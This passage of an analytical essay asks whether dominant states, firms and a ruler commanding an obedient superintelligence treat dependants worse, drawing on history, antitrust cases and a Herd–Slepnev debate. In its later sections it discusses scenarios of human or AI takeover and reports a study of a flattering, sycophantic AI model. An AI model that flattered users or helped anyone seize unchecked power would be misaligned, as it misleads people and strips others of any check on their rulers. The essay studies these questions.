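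Waltz doubted that such rules bind anyone. He argued that strong states create institutions and keep them only while those institutions serve the states' interests. President Nixon broke with the monetary system set up in 1944 when it stopped suiting the United States in 1971. American restraint was also selective. The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Guatemala and Chile while it was consulting its European allies. It needed western Europe's cooperation against the Soviet Union far more than Guatemala's, so its conduct fits the dependence effect at least as well as it fits a general habit of restraint.

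### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that a dominant power can act against its own interests. After profiting from slavery for more than a century, Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next 60 years suppressing other countries' trade. Its navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign and that it cost nearly 2% of national income a year, much of it through higher sugar prices and lost trade.

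Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argued that Britain gave up slavery out of self-interest, because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and no longer worth protecting. But Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that the slave economy was still growing in 1807. A narrower argument from self-interest holds up better. Once Britain had stopped trading in slaves, its sugar planters wanted foreign competitors to lose their supply too. This can explain support for the treaties and patrols, but not why Britain then freed the slaves in its own colonies, which raised the planters' costs. Parliament did pay the owners £20 million in compensation, and it paid the freed people nothing.

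Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's action against slavery to domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who stood outside the established church, regarded slavery as a national sin and had enough votes to decide between closely matched parties. Governments met their demands in order to stay in office. Enslaved people had no leverage over Britain, but people who cared about them did. This leverage depended on the government being able to lose its majority in Parliament. A ruler who faced no such risk would have acted on the campaigners' concern only if he or she happened to share it.

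Britain could run its campaign against the slave trade only because its navy was dominant. It searched the ships of weaker countries, sometimes without their consent. In 1850 it entered Brazilian ports to burn slave ships, and Brazil then ended its slave trade. Britain bombarded Lagos in 1851, partly to stop the trade, and annexed the town ten years later. The people of Lagos could reasonably have questioned whether Britain cared more about ending the trade or controlling the town.

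### Imbalance or fanaticism?

People have recently argued online about whether the worst atrocities came from too much power or from bad values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and several co-authors, names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. It defines fanaticism as moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means.

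Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, replied that people commit atrocities without much ideology, and named the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as the largest in history. In his view, the Mongols had an unusually effective way of fighting, the colonisers had better technology, and both took what they could. He also argued that good values are no safeguard, because values drift. He reasoned that others can keep a powerful actor kind only if they can influence it against its will, which amounts to having power over it, so he would spread power out.

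Althaus answered that wars are more likely between equals. He argued that the period of American dominance, from about 1990 to 2015, was unusually peaceful, so what matters is who holds the power. He contrasted Leopold with William Bentinck, the governor-general of India who banned the burning of widows.

Both sides overstate their case. The great powers were at peace with each other after 1990, but those years also included the American invasion of Iraq and the genocide in Rwanda, where between half a million and a million people died while the United States kept out. The comparison with Leopold is weaker than it looks, because French companies that copied his system across the river committed similar abuses, as did a rubber company in Peru. Leopold's character may have made his rule worse, but rubber, guns and a lack of witnesses led to much the same cruelty under other people. Slepnev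 says little about the world wars, in which fairly equal powers killed tens of millions.

The decision rule helps to separate the two kinds of atrocity. An indifferent conqueror gives others a weight near zero and stops harming them when it no longer gains from doing so. A fanatic gives them a *negative* weight and counts their losses as a gain. Suppose a killing campaign would leave a regime 10 units worse off and its victims 100 units worse off, and nobody can resist. With a weight of 0, the regime's total is −10, so it doesn't go ahead. With a weight of −0.5, the total is −10 + 50 = +40, so it does. Nazi Germany used trains, guards and skilled workers to murder Jews while it was losing a war, which an indifferent conqueror like the East India Company would have had no reason to do.

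On this account, Slepnev is right that harm from both greed and fanaticism is possible because the victims lack the power to stop it. The peasants of Bengal could not stop the tax collectors, and the victims of the Holocaust could not stop the killing. Althaus is also right that fanaticism adds victims whom greed would have spared.

### The cases nobody remembers

All these examples come from a skewed record, because historians write about massacres far more than about neighbours left in peace. Imagine 1,000 cases in which one state could have crushed another, of which 50 ended in mass killing. If books describe 45 of the massacres and only 50 of the 950 peaceful cases, a reader will conclude that almost half of all such cases end in mass killing, when only 5% do. A list of the ten worst atrocities is the extreme case, because it leaves out all the fanatical movements and overwhelming armies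 that did nothing comparable.

Studies that include cases without genocide, as *Why Genocide Occurs* does, avoid the worst of this. But it is still hard to tell whether a stronger state held back out of kindness or because the weaker one submitted. A weak state that gives its neighbour whatever it asks for won't appear on a list of victims, and if the Melians had agreed to pay tribute, few people would have heard of them. Some violence is also missing from the record, particularly where the victims left no writing and nobody like Morel was counting the cargo.

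Sweden had more than twice Norway's population in 1905, when Norway declared that it was leaving their union. Both countries moved troops to the border, but after a few weeks of negotiation Sweden let Norway go. Swedish leaders may have respected the Norwegians' wishes, or they may have thought the union wasn't worth a war, since Norway had spent the previous decade building forts and buying guns.

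## How do firms treat customers, suppliers and workers once they dominate?

Unlike the East India Company, most dominant firms have no soldiers or tax collectors to take what they want, but they can offer a worse deal to people who have no better alternative. Economists can often measure how much worse by comparing customers or workers who have alternatives with those who don't.

### What a monopolist charges

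In 1934 Abba Lerner published a formula for the price at which a firm makes the most profit:

(P − C) / P = 1 / ε

A firm's most profitable price depends on the cost of making one more unit and on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage of its sales that the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make. If rivals sell something similar, the elasticity might be 5, and the most profitable price is $12.50. If the rivals disappear and the elasticity falls to 2, the most profitable price is $20, even though the owners are no greedier than before.

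A firm that cared about its customers would charge less. If it counted each dollar they lost as w dollars of its own, the right-hand side would become (1 − w) / ε. With a weight of 0.2 and no rivals, the firm would charge $16.67, which is still more than the $12.50 that a firm with rivals and a weight of zero would charge. The firm without rivals would need a weight of 0.6 to charge $12.50, so in this example competition keeps the price as low as a fairly kind owner would.

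Google has raised prices for its advertisers while dominating American search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company, which handled about 90% of American searches, had illegally protected its monopoly. Advertisers bid in an auction to appear beside search results, but Google sets the auction's rules. Mehta found that Google had changed those rules in ways that raised prices by 5% to 15%, without losing enough business to make the increases unprofitable. Google raised prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations, and it did so without considering rivals' prices.

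Hospitals also charge more when they have less competition. In *The Price Ain't Right?* (2019), Zack Cooper and three other economists found that American hospitals with no nearby rival charged private insurers about 12% more than hospitals with at least four. When two hospitals within five miles of each other merged, their prices rose by more than 6%.

### Monopolies with falling prices

Defenders of large firms often cite Standard Oil. John D. Rockefeller's company went from about a tenth of American oil refining in 1870 to about nine-tenths by 1880, yet the price of kerosene, a lamp fuel, fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885. Most of that fall came in the 1870s, while Standard Oil was still absorbing its rivals and crude oil was plentiful. But the company's size did reduce costs. The historian Alfred Chandler estimated that Standard Oil cut the cost of refining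 a gallon from about 1.5 cents to half a cent in the 1880s by concentrating production in a few very large refineries.

Even an indifferent monopolist passes on some of its savings. If the firm in the example above used its size to cut its costs from $10 to $4, its most profitable price would fall from $20 to $8. Customers would then pay less than the $12.50 they paid when the firm had rivals, but more than the $5 it would charge with both the lower costs and rivals. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether several firms could each have reached the lower cost.

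Standard Oil probably charged customers as much as it could. In 1907 the federal Bureau of Corporations reported that the company's prices were higher in districts without competitors than in districts with them.

The savings from size don't always reach customers. Miller and Coors combined their American beer businesses in 2008. Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg (2015) estimated that shorter delivery routes had almost exactly offset the effect of weaker competition on prices. But in 2017, Weinberg and Nathan Miller compared the same beers with imported ones and found that prices had risen by about 6% at both the merged company and its largest rival.

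Fear of new competitors can also hold prices down. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2008) studied what American airlines did when Southwest, a low-cost rival, began serving both ends of a route without yet flying between them. The airlines already on the route cut their fares at once, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on those fares came before it started flying the route. A dominant firm may therefore behave well as long as it thinks someone could challenge it.

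### Does quality fall too?

Theory is less clear about quality. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence pointed out that a firm sets quality to suit the customers closest to leaving, because the others will stay anyway. Suppose an improvement would cost $5 per customer. The average customer values it at $9, but those closest to leaving value it at $3. The firm can raise its price by only $3 without losing them, so it doesn't make the improvement, even though customers as a group would gain more than it costs. If those closest to leaving cared most about quality, the firm would provide more of it than the average customer thinks is worth paying for.

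In 2020 a Google study concluded that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Judge Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a firm with strong rivals would have to worry about users leaving. The study shows how little leverage users had, but it doesn't show that Google made search worse. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine and had kept improving it. Worse results bring in no money by themselves, so Google would have needed some other reason to allow them, such as saving on engineers or selling more advertisements.

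Hospital mergers provide more direct evidence. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that didn't. Patients' ratings of their experience at the acquired hospitals fell by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move an average hospital from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. Death rates and readmissions didn't detectably change. Patients' experience worsened even though hospitals may have more reason to fix rudeness and delays than poor medicine, since patients may notice them more easily. The sample covers acquisitions in general, including those that didn't reduce local competition, so it may understate the effect of losing a competitor.

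The strongest evidence against a general decline in quality comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, argued that Meta had made Facebook and Instagram worse by adding advertisements and neglecting posts from friends. Judge James Boasberg rejected both claims, finding that the advertisements had become more relevant as their number grew and that Meta had added many new features. When Facebook showed some users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, the time they spent on it barely changed. Instagram users who had Reels, a feed of short videos from strangers, spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it.

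Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer Meta's apps from ten years earlier. But he left open whether the apps were worse than they would have been with more competition. That is hard to prove because nobody can observe the apps Meta would have built, just as kerosene buyers in 1885 could not observe what they would have been sold in a more competitive market.

He also relied heavily on how long people use the apps, which is an imperfect guide to whether they benefit. Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists (2023) asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up Instagram for a month. The average was $47 if other students kept using it. But students would pay $10 on average to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up together. Many of them apparently used Instagram because the others did.

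### Lock-in

Losing contact with other users is one example of a switching cost, which is anything a customer loses by moving to a rival. Paul Klemperer and other economists worked out in the 1980s how such costs affect prices over time. Suppose a service costs $10 a year to provide, and switching to another provider costs a customer $6 in time and lost files. In the second year, the firm can charge its existing customers up to $16, because moving to a rival that charges $10 would also cost them $16 in total. Firms know this in advance, so they compete for new customers by cutting the first-year price to $4. The firm's aim is the same in both years, even though the price rise makes it look as if it has gone from generous to greedy.

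These customers pay $20 over two years, the same as they would have paid if switching were free. They are worse off when they don't expect the second price, or when only one firm is trying to win them. A firm that has already signed up nearly everyone also has few new customers left to attract with low prices.

The writer Cory Doctorow popularized a version of this idea in 2023 under the name *enshittification*. In his account, an online platform first treats its users well. Once they can't easily leave, it exploits them to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. It then exploits those businesses too, when they have no other way to reach the users. Doctorow chose platforms that had become worse, so his examples can't show how often this happens.

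At the Meta trial, executives described part of this sequence, testifying that they first built products people liked and then added advertisements. The ratio of advertisements to other posts on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022, while a new tab showing only friends' posts had no advertisements. Boasberg saw this as an ordinary way to launch a product. It doesn't require a monopoly, and customers can still leave once the advertisements appear if something better comes along. As TikTok became popular with young American adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter.

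### Terms for users and sellers

A firm can change the terms of its service even if it charges users nothing. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan argued that Facebook won users from MySpace partly by promising them privacy, then dropped its promises as its rivals disappeared. Facebook's early privacy policy promised not to use cookies, small files that let websites recognise a visitor, to collect private information. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, but it backed down after users objected.

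From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies. In 2012 it proposed ending these votes, and 88% of the roughly 670,000 people who took part objected. The result would have been binding only if 30% of users, about 300 million people, had voted, so Facebook ended the votes. In 2014, after MySpace had collapsed and Facebook had bought Instagram, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites to target advertisements.

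The timing fits Srinivasan's account, but Facebook had also gone public in 2012 and was under pressure to earn more from each user. Many smaller advertising companies with no dominant position also tracked people across websites, so Facebook didn't need a monopoly to want the data. Its dominance probably had more effect on how users could respond, since leaving meant losing touch with friends who stayed.

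In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its terms for users, as reported in Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. Users had to let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, and the Commission said Meta should also have offered a less personalised version.

Sellers on Amazon say they are similarly stuck. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that fees for selling, advertising and delivery take close to half of a typical seller's revenue. They also allege that Amazon makes products hard to find if the seller offers them more cheaply elsewhere. According to the complaint, Amazon made search results worse for shoppers by filling them with listings that sellers paid for, including irrelevant ones it called "defects", because the advertising earned more than the company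 lost in sales.

Amazon replies that many of the fees are for optional services, such as storage and delivery, that sellers would otherwise have to buy from someone else. The judge allowed most of the case to continue in 2024 and later set a trial for February 2027. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Workers

An employer can gain power over wages much as a seller gains power over prices. Suppose a nurse's work is worth $50 an hour to a hospital. If the hospital would lose 9% of its nurses by cutting pay 1%, its most profitable wage is $45. If it would lose only 4%, because few other hospitals are nearby, its most profitable wage is $40.

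In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt followed pay at American hospitals after mergers. Four years after mergers that greatly reduced the number of separate local employers, nurses and pharmacy staff earned nearly 7% less than they otherwise would have, and skilled staff in other jobs, such as administration, earned about 4% less. The mergers had no detectable effect on the pay of cleaners and kitchen staff, who could do the same work in a hotel or a school.

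Prager and Schmitt also looked at mergers between hospitals in different areas, which leave workers with as many local employers as before. Those mergers didn't slow wage growth, so new management alone probably doesn't explain the lower pay. Where mergers did slow wage growth, the effect was smaller if unions were strong. This fits Emerson's argument that the weaker side can regain some power by acting together. It also fits the finding that migrants in the United Arab Emirates earned more once they could change jobs.

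### Help from the courts

Customers who can't leave may still get help from a court, but it takes a long time. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020. Judge Mehta ruled against the company in 2024, and in September 2025 he decided not to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals but allowed Google to keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine. He also ordered Google to give rivals data and search results.

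Google and the government both appealed. Google says it earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*), and the government wants the payments to stop (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). They have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), when the case will be more than six years old.

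Meta won partly because its market had changed during the lawsuit. On 18 November 2025, Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. He put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, which left Meta with about 30% of the time Americans spent on such apps. Even without YouTube in that market, Meta's share would have been at most 54%, down from 58% in 2022, and he held that this would not be a monopoly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that he did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

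The FTC has appealed, arguing that the court should have assessed Meta's position as of 2020, when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If Judge Boasberg's reading of the law stands, a firm could exploit its users for years and keep the companies it had bought, as long as a strong rival appeared before the trial ended.

Similarly, Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen to about two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court broke up the company in 1911, because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had let competitors in.

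### Which harms recur?

Dominance most reliably leads to higher prices, and it also lowers pay where workers have few other employers. Dominant firms often seem to impose worse terms too, but in the best-known examples, the evidence about Facebook is based on timing and the allegations against Amazon are unproven. The effect on quality is much less predictable. Google kept improving its products while users had little leverage over it. Meta also kept improving its products, and its users had little leverage too if the FTC is right. Patients' ratings of the merged hospitals fell modestly, with no apparent rise in deaths.

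Dominant firms also treat people differently according to how easily those people could leave. Boasberg found that Meta shows more advertisements to users it predicts are least likely to cut back in response. Standard Oil charged more where it had no rivals, and merged hospitals held down the pay of nurses but apparently not of cleaners. Within each firm the same managers were in charge of both groups, so a general change in their character can't explain the difference. These are examples of the dependence effect, but they don't rule out corruption as well. Managers might also have come to care less about everyone over the years, and comparisons within one firm at one time would miss that.

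The effects might be larger for a firm with decisive capability. Insurers could still bargain with the hospitals that had no nearby rival, and Google's advertisers could spend their money on television or social media. These firms also needed people to buy their products, look at their advertisements or work for them, so they had a reason not to drive people away altogether. A company that used AI systems to do its work and sold mainly to other companies might not have that reason.

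## Could secure power make its holder more generous?

An actor that needs nobody has less reason to look after people, but it may also have less reason to hurt them. Leopold II's regime brutalised people in the Congo to get rubber, and the Athenians destroyed Melos because they feared that sparing it would make them look weak. Someone who controlled a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, might not need anyone's labour or have any rivals to fear. If security does make powerful people more generous, such a person would treat others better than past rulers did.

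Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in detail that secure power could make its holder more generous in an August 2026 debate with Vladimir Slepnev. They exchanged drafts for about a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's, and published both statements with Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Both would prefer that nobody built artificial superintelligence (ASI), or that it acted on good values instead of obeying its owner. They disagreed about what to expect if it obeys one person or a few.

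### Herd's argument

Herd thinks past rulers were cruel mainly because of material need, fear and bad information. Russian nobles lived off their serfs, and he says some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. He says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it. Monarchs had reason to be afraid, since losing the throne could mean torture and death. As an example of bad information, a Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed.

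An obedient superintelligence would remove all three causes. It could produce whatever its owner wanted, protect him from everyone else, and tell him the truth when he asked. He could make his subjects richer than kings with little more than an order.

Herd also argues that most people wish others more good than ill, and that decades or centuries of safety, honest advice and criticism would improve them. He writes that secure power "probably purifies", meaning that it makes a person's values more coherent. He accepts that this would make a thoroughly bad person worse.

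He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He gives mediocre futures almost no chance because he expects a ruler to tire of them eventually. But that could take so long that many people would live and die before the improvement came. He jokes that everyone might have to celebrate a ruler's personal holiday for "a decade or a millennium". He describes the psychological evidence as indirect and his conclusions as too uncertain to bet the future on.

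His case for concentrating power also depends on how bad the alternative is. If many people had AI that could invent weapons or build stronger AI, one vicious user might be able to cause a catastrophe. Slepnev replied that defences would improve too, so an AI in one basement could cure a virus made in another. Herd answered that defence would have to work against every kind of attack. Their dispute is about how dangerous other people would be, so settling it either way would not show that a secure ruler would be kind.

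### What would cruelty still gain?

A commenter on Herd's essay objected that harming people for a small profit is what evil people do, so a profit motive doesn't excuse past cruelty. The decision rule supports this objection, because someone who inflicts a loss of 1,000 on others to gain 10, when nobody can retaliate, must give others a weight below 0.01.

Herd replied that the owner of a superintelligence would have no profit to make. The rule also supports this reply. If harming people gains the ruler nothing, then g = 0 and any positive weight on their welfare is enough to stop him. But an almost indifferent ruler is safe to live under only if harming people gains him practically nothing. With a weight of 0.001, a gain of 2 would justify a harm of 1,000, since 2 − (0.001 × 1,000) = +1.

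Slepnev doubts that secure power would make its holder more generous, because some people want to dominate others for its own sake. He argues that they would still need people to submit to them, even if machines supplied their food and palaces. Another commenter points out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd thinks the easiest way for a ruler to be admired is to give people what they want, though he grants that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him.

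Experiments suggest that it isn't rare for people to harm others when they gain nothing by it. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) let paired players destroy some of each other's money for no gain. When the victim couldn't tell whether the other player or chance was to blame, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. The sums were small and the players were equals, so this is weak evidence of what someone would do to a whole population. People also give money to strangers who can't reward them. Christoph Engel (2011) pooled hundreds of experiments in which one person divided a sum with another who had no say, and found that people gave away 28% on average. A ruler may well have both impulses, since both seem to be common.

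### Slave owners' advice to one another

In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses *Advice Among Masters*, a 1980 collection of writings by slave owners in the American South. The book led him to think that owners used pain mostly to enforce rules that had little to do with shirking, theft or escape, rather than to get more work out of people, as he had assumed. The rules covered when to sleep, how to wash, what to wear, whom to marry, whom to talk to and which church to attend. Owners most often punished breaches with beatings. Some argued against letting slaves visit neighbouring plantations, where they might learn of more lenient rules.

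Hanson suspects that people unconsciously tend to show dominance through paternalism, making rules they say are for the other person's good. If he is right, wealth won't stop a ruler from doing this.

Many of the rules did serve the owners' interests, however. A child born into slavery belonged to the mother's owner, so an owner lost money when his male slaves married women on other plantations. Keeping people healthy protected an expensive investment, and limits on travel made escape and revolt harder. The book also collects advice that owners gave one another, and they had reason to present themselves as strict parents. Solomon Northup, who was enslaved in Louisiana for 12 years, described how each person's cotton was weighed at the end of the day and those who had picked too little were whipped. Hanson therefore probably underestimates how much of the violence served to extract work. Slave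 owners also weren't secure, since they lived in fear of rebellion. But profit and fear don't easily explain the rules about clothes and churchgoing, so some of Hanson's evidence still holds.

Paternalism complicates Herd's argument because a ruler who cares more about people can be more willing to impose harmful policies on them. Suppose a ruler thinks that banning a religion would benefit its followers by 50 units, when it would really cost them 50, and that enforcing the ban would cost the ruler 10. A ruler who gives the followers' welfare no weight won't ban the religion. One who gives it a weight of 0.8 counts the supposed benefit as 40, expects a net gain of 30, and bans it. Slepnev's examples are a ruler who imposes conversion therapy on gay people and one who tries to create a New Soviet Man. An honest AI could tell the ruler that the ban would make the followers miserable, but a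 ruler who believed their souls were at stake might still think the ban was good for them.

### Would the holder ask for correction?

Rulers have sometimes punished people for telling them the truth. In 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and purged others who had raised doubts. The famine continued until 1961 and killed at least 15 million people in all. Better information would have helped only if Mao had been willing to act on it.

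Slepnev expects rulers to insist on a yes-man AI, citing the American government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI. But a ruler who refuses to have an AI that disobeys could still want an accurate one. Herd thinks an owner would have to ask a superintelligence to flatter him, and would remember having asked. Herd also concedes that leaders tend to drop people who raise painful questions, and may tell their AI to be sycophantic.

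People may not notice that they prefer flattery. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), participants talked to an AI model about their personal conflicts. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly. Nobody had told them it was flattering them, so the result doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had known.

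Another commenter doubted that a comfortable ruler would ever ask for help to become a better person. Suppose the chance that he asks is 1 in 10,000 each day. Over 50 years, the chance that he asks at least once is about 84%, and this kind of reasoning favours Herd. But suppose there is also a 3 in 10,000 chance each day that he asks for something that would prevent him from ever seeking such help, such as an AI that never troubles him again. The chance that he ever asks for help to become better is then only 25%, however long he lives.

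Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change, and that the average person's existing values would be good enough. This simplifies his argument, but he can no longer claim that power improves people. His argument also doesn't cover anyone whose values are worse than average.

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same values, either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but if their directions differ even slightly, they will be far apart after 100 miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler whom nobody could pressure might never make that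 kind of change.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set a much higher standard than Herd does. They ask whether people would achieve most of the value the future could hold, while Herd would call it a good outcome if people lived well and the ruler kept a large share for his own projects. Moorhouse and MacAskill could be right to doubt that reflection leads to the best future even if Herd is right that most people would be comfortable.

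### Cheap generosity

The hope that people would at least be comfortable rests largely on how little it would cost to provide for them. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander argues half-jokingly that, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst that could happen to an ordinary person under an AI oligarchy is to own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander writes more cautiously in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that a little redistribution and private charity might let the poor live like kings. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also argues that abundance could leave most people all right even under an extreme dictatorship.

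In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects a similar argument, that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because it would be giving up only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. He says Bernard Arnault would refuse a request for $77.18, which is about the same share of his fortune, then $170 billion.

Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that don't care about people, whereas most human rulers care about them a little. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, far more than the $77.18 in Yudkowsky's example. But rich people give to causes they choose, so others can't use the size of a fortune to predict what they will receive.

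In the first section's example, an almost indifferent actor gave up 1 to provide a benefit that it valued at 10. Under the same decision rule, it would choose a project that it valued at 20 if that project needed the same resources. Abundance helps because few people want a thousandth palace, but it helps less if the ruler has a project that never ends, such as filling galaxies with copies of himself. Slepnev suggests that a ruler might also create new beings that he likes better than us. Even a very kind ruler might do this if the new beings got more happiness out of the same resources.

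Slepnev adds that rival overlords would have nothing to spare, because whoever gave most away would fall behind. But a small gift might not set a rival back much. Suppose two rivals can each grow by 50% a year, and one gives away 1% of its growth, so it grows by 49.5%. After ten years it is only about 3% smaller than the other. It would lose only if a lead that small decided the contest.

### Who wins, and when do they feel safe?

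Security can improve the conduct of someone with absolute power only after they have gained it. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects people who would seize such power to be more self-obsessed and callous than most, and some to be vengeful or sadistic. But he also thinks callous people often do harm to gain something, so such a person might behave better once nobody could threaten them.

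The future emperor Augustus helped draw up lists of enemies to be killed in 43 BC, but ruled fairly mildly once he had beaten all his rivals. The philosopher Seneca held him up as a model to Nero, yet called this mildness worn-out cruelty rather than mercy. Stalin, by contrast, had defeated every open rival by 1937, but over the next two years his police shot about 680,000 people, many of them for imaginary conspiracies. He was probably much safer than he felt. An honest AI might have told him so, but he would have had to be willing to believe it.

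Research on elected judges provides better evidence that security can make powerful people gentler. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer when they were close to re-election than just after it. Defendants benefited when voters couldn't soon remove a judge, but that was because voters wanted harsh sentences. The law still limited what any judge could do.

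Mancur Olson's explanation of why secure rulers may govern better depends on their needing their subjects' taxes, so it would not hold under full automation. In a 1993 article, he compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and leaves, with a stationary one, who protects his victims because he plans to tax them for years and so gains from their prosperity.

If the winner turned out to be terrible, nobody could remove him. On Herd's figures, a 10% chance of this would outweigh a 90% chance of success if the bad outcome were more than nine times as bad as the good outcome is good. If the chance were 1%, the bad outcome would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Permanent torture of a whole population might well be that bad. Herd thinks sharing control among a few cooperative people would reduce the risk. If five people ruled by majority and each independently had a 5% chance of being terrible,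 the chance of a terrible majority would be only about 0.1%. But people who had all won the same ruthless contest would probably resemble one another, which would raise the risk above 0.1%.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* goes much further, estimating that a near-ideal future is most likely if between 10,000 and a million people hold power. The estimate assumes that these people differ as much as randomly chosen people do, and it leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as unfairness.

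### A kind master

Some people object to absolute power even if its holder never misuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any moment without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this *domination*, and thinks people are free only if nobody has such power over them.

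Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, applies this idea to a single dominant AI project. If one organisation could take over the world, everyone else would be at its mercy, and he thinks there would be something illegitimate about that even if it treated them well. He contrasts this with gaining influence by persuading people or selling them things. He doesn't rule out building such a project, since the alternatives may be worse, but he would trust the people deciding more if they admitted that it was a kind of evil.

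This objection concerns only the r term in the decision rule, which is the penalty that others can impose on the ruler. If r is zero for both rulers, one with a weight of 1 dominates people as much as one with a weight of 0, so evidence about how kind secure rulers are cannot answer the objection.

Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely someone is to interfere, so a person whose master will almost certainly leave him alone has lost very little of it. But people might still flatter a kind ruler and keep quiet, because they couldn't be sure that he would stay kind. Herd said in the debate that people have little say in a democracy either. That is true of one voter, but voters together can dismiss a government, which the subjects of a secure ruler could not do.

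### What could anyone test beforehand?

Different premises decide different parts of the argument, and only some of them can be tested in advance.

| Claim | What decides it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The holder won't hurt people | Whether harm still gains the holder anything, including pleasure or status | Give people secure power and make harm unprofitable |
| The holder will give people a good life | Whether the holder values their benefit more than the best other use of the resources | Study what very rich people give, and to whom |
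| The holder will improve | Whether the holder seeks correction before shutting it out | Let people choose between an honest AI and one labelled as flattering |
| Concentrated power is the lesser evil | How likely and how bad the worst outcomes are, compared with those of spreading AI widely | Only parts, such as how well defences work |
| Absolute power wrongs people even if used kindly | Whether being at someone's mercy is itself a wrong | None, since this is a moral question |

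Researchers could test the security effect by choosing leaders at random and letting followers vote out only some of them. No leader would earn anything by harming followers. If the secure leaders did less harm than the others, that would support Herd's view, and if many of them still did harm, that would support Slepnev's. The Swiss experiment in which leaders divided money with their followers couldn't distinguish between these views, because every leader's position was secure and leaders always earned more by harming followers.

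Herd's highest estimates depend on what centuries of absolute power would do to someone and on what a ruler would want after using AI to alter his own mind, and no experiment can show either.

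## Have AI developers kept the promises they made when they were smaller?

Nobody has yet held absolute power through AI, but several AI developers have grown enormously within a few years. When they were smaller, they made promises about how they would behave if they succeeded, so their later conduct is an early test, within the AI industry itself, of the predictions.

### Why early promises are cheap

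A start-up that promises to share its winnings gives up nothing unless it succeeds. Suppose the promise brings in staff and goodwill worth 5, and would cost the company 200 if it succeeded, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected cost is 2, so the promise is worth making. If the company does succeed, keeping the promise costs the full 200. Under the decision rule, it will then break the promise unless its concern for the people who would lose out, plus the penalty it expects, comes to at least 200. This may happen even if the founders were sincere when they made the promise and have not become greedier since.

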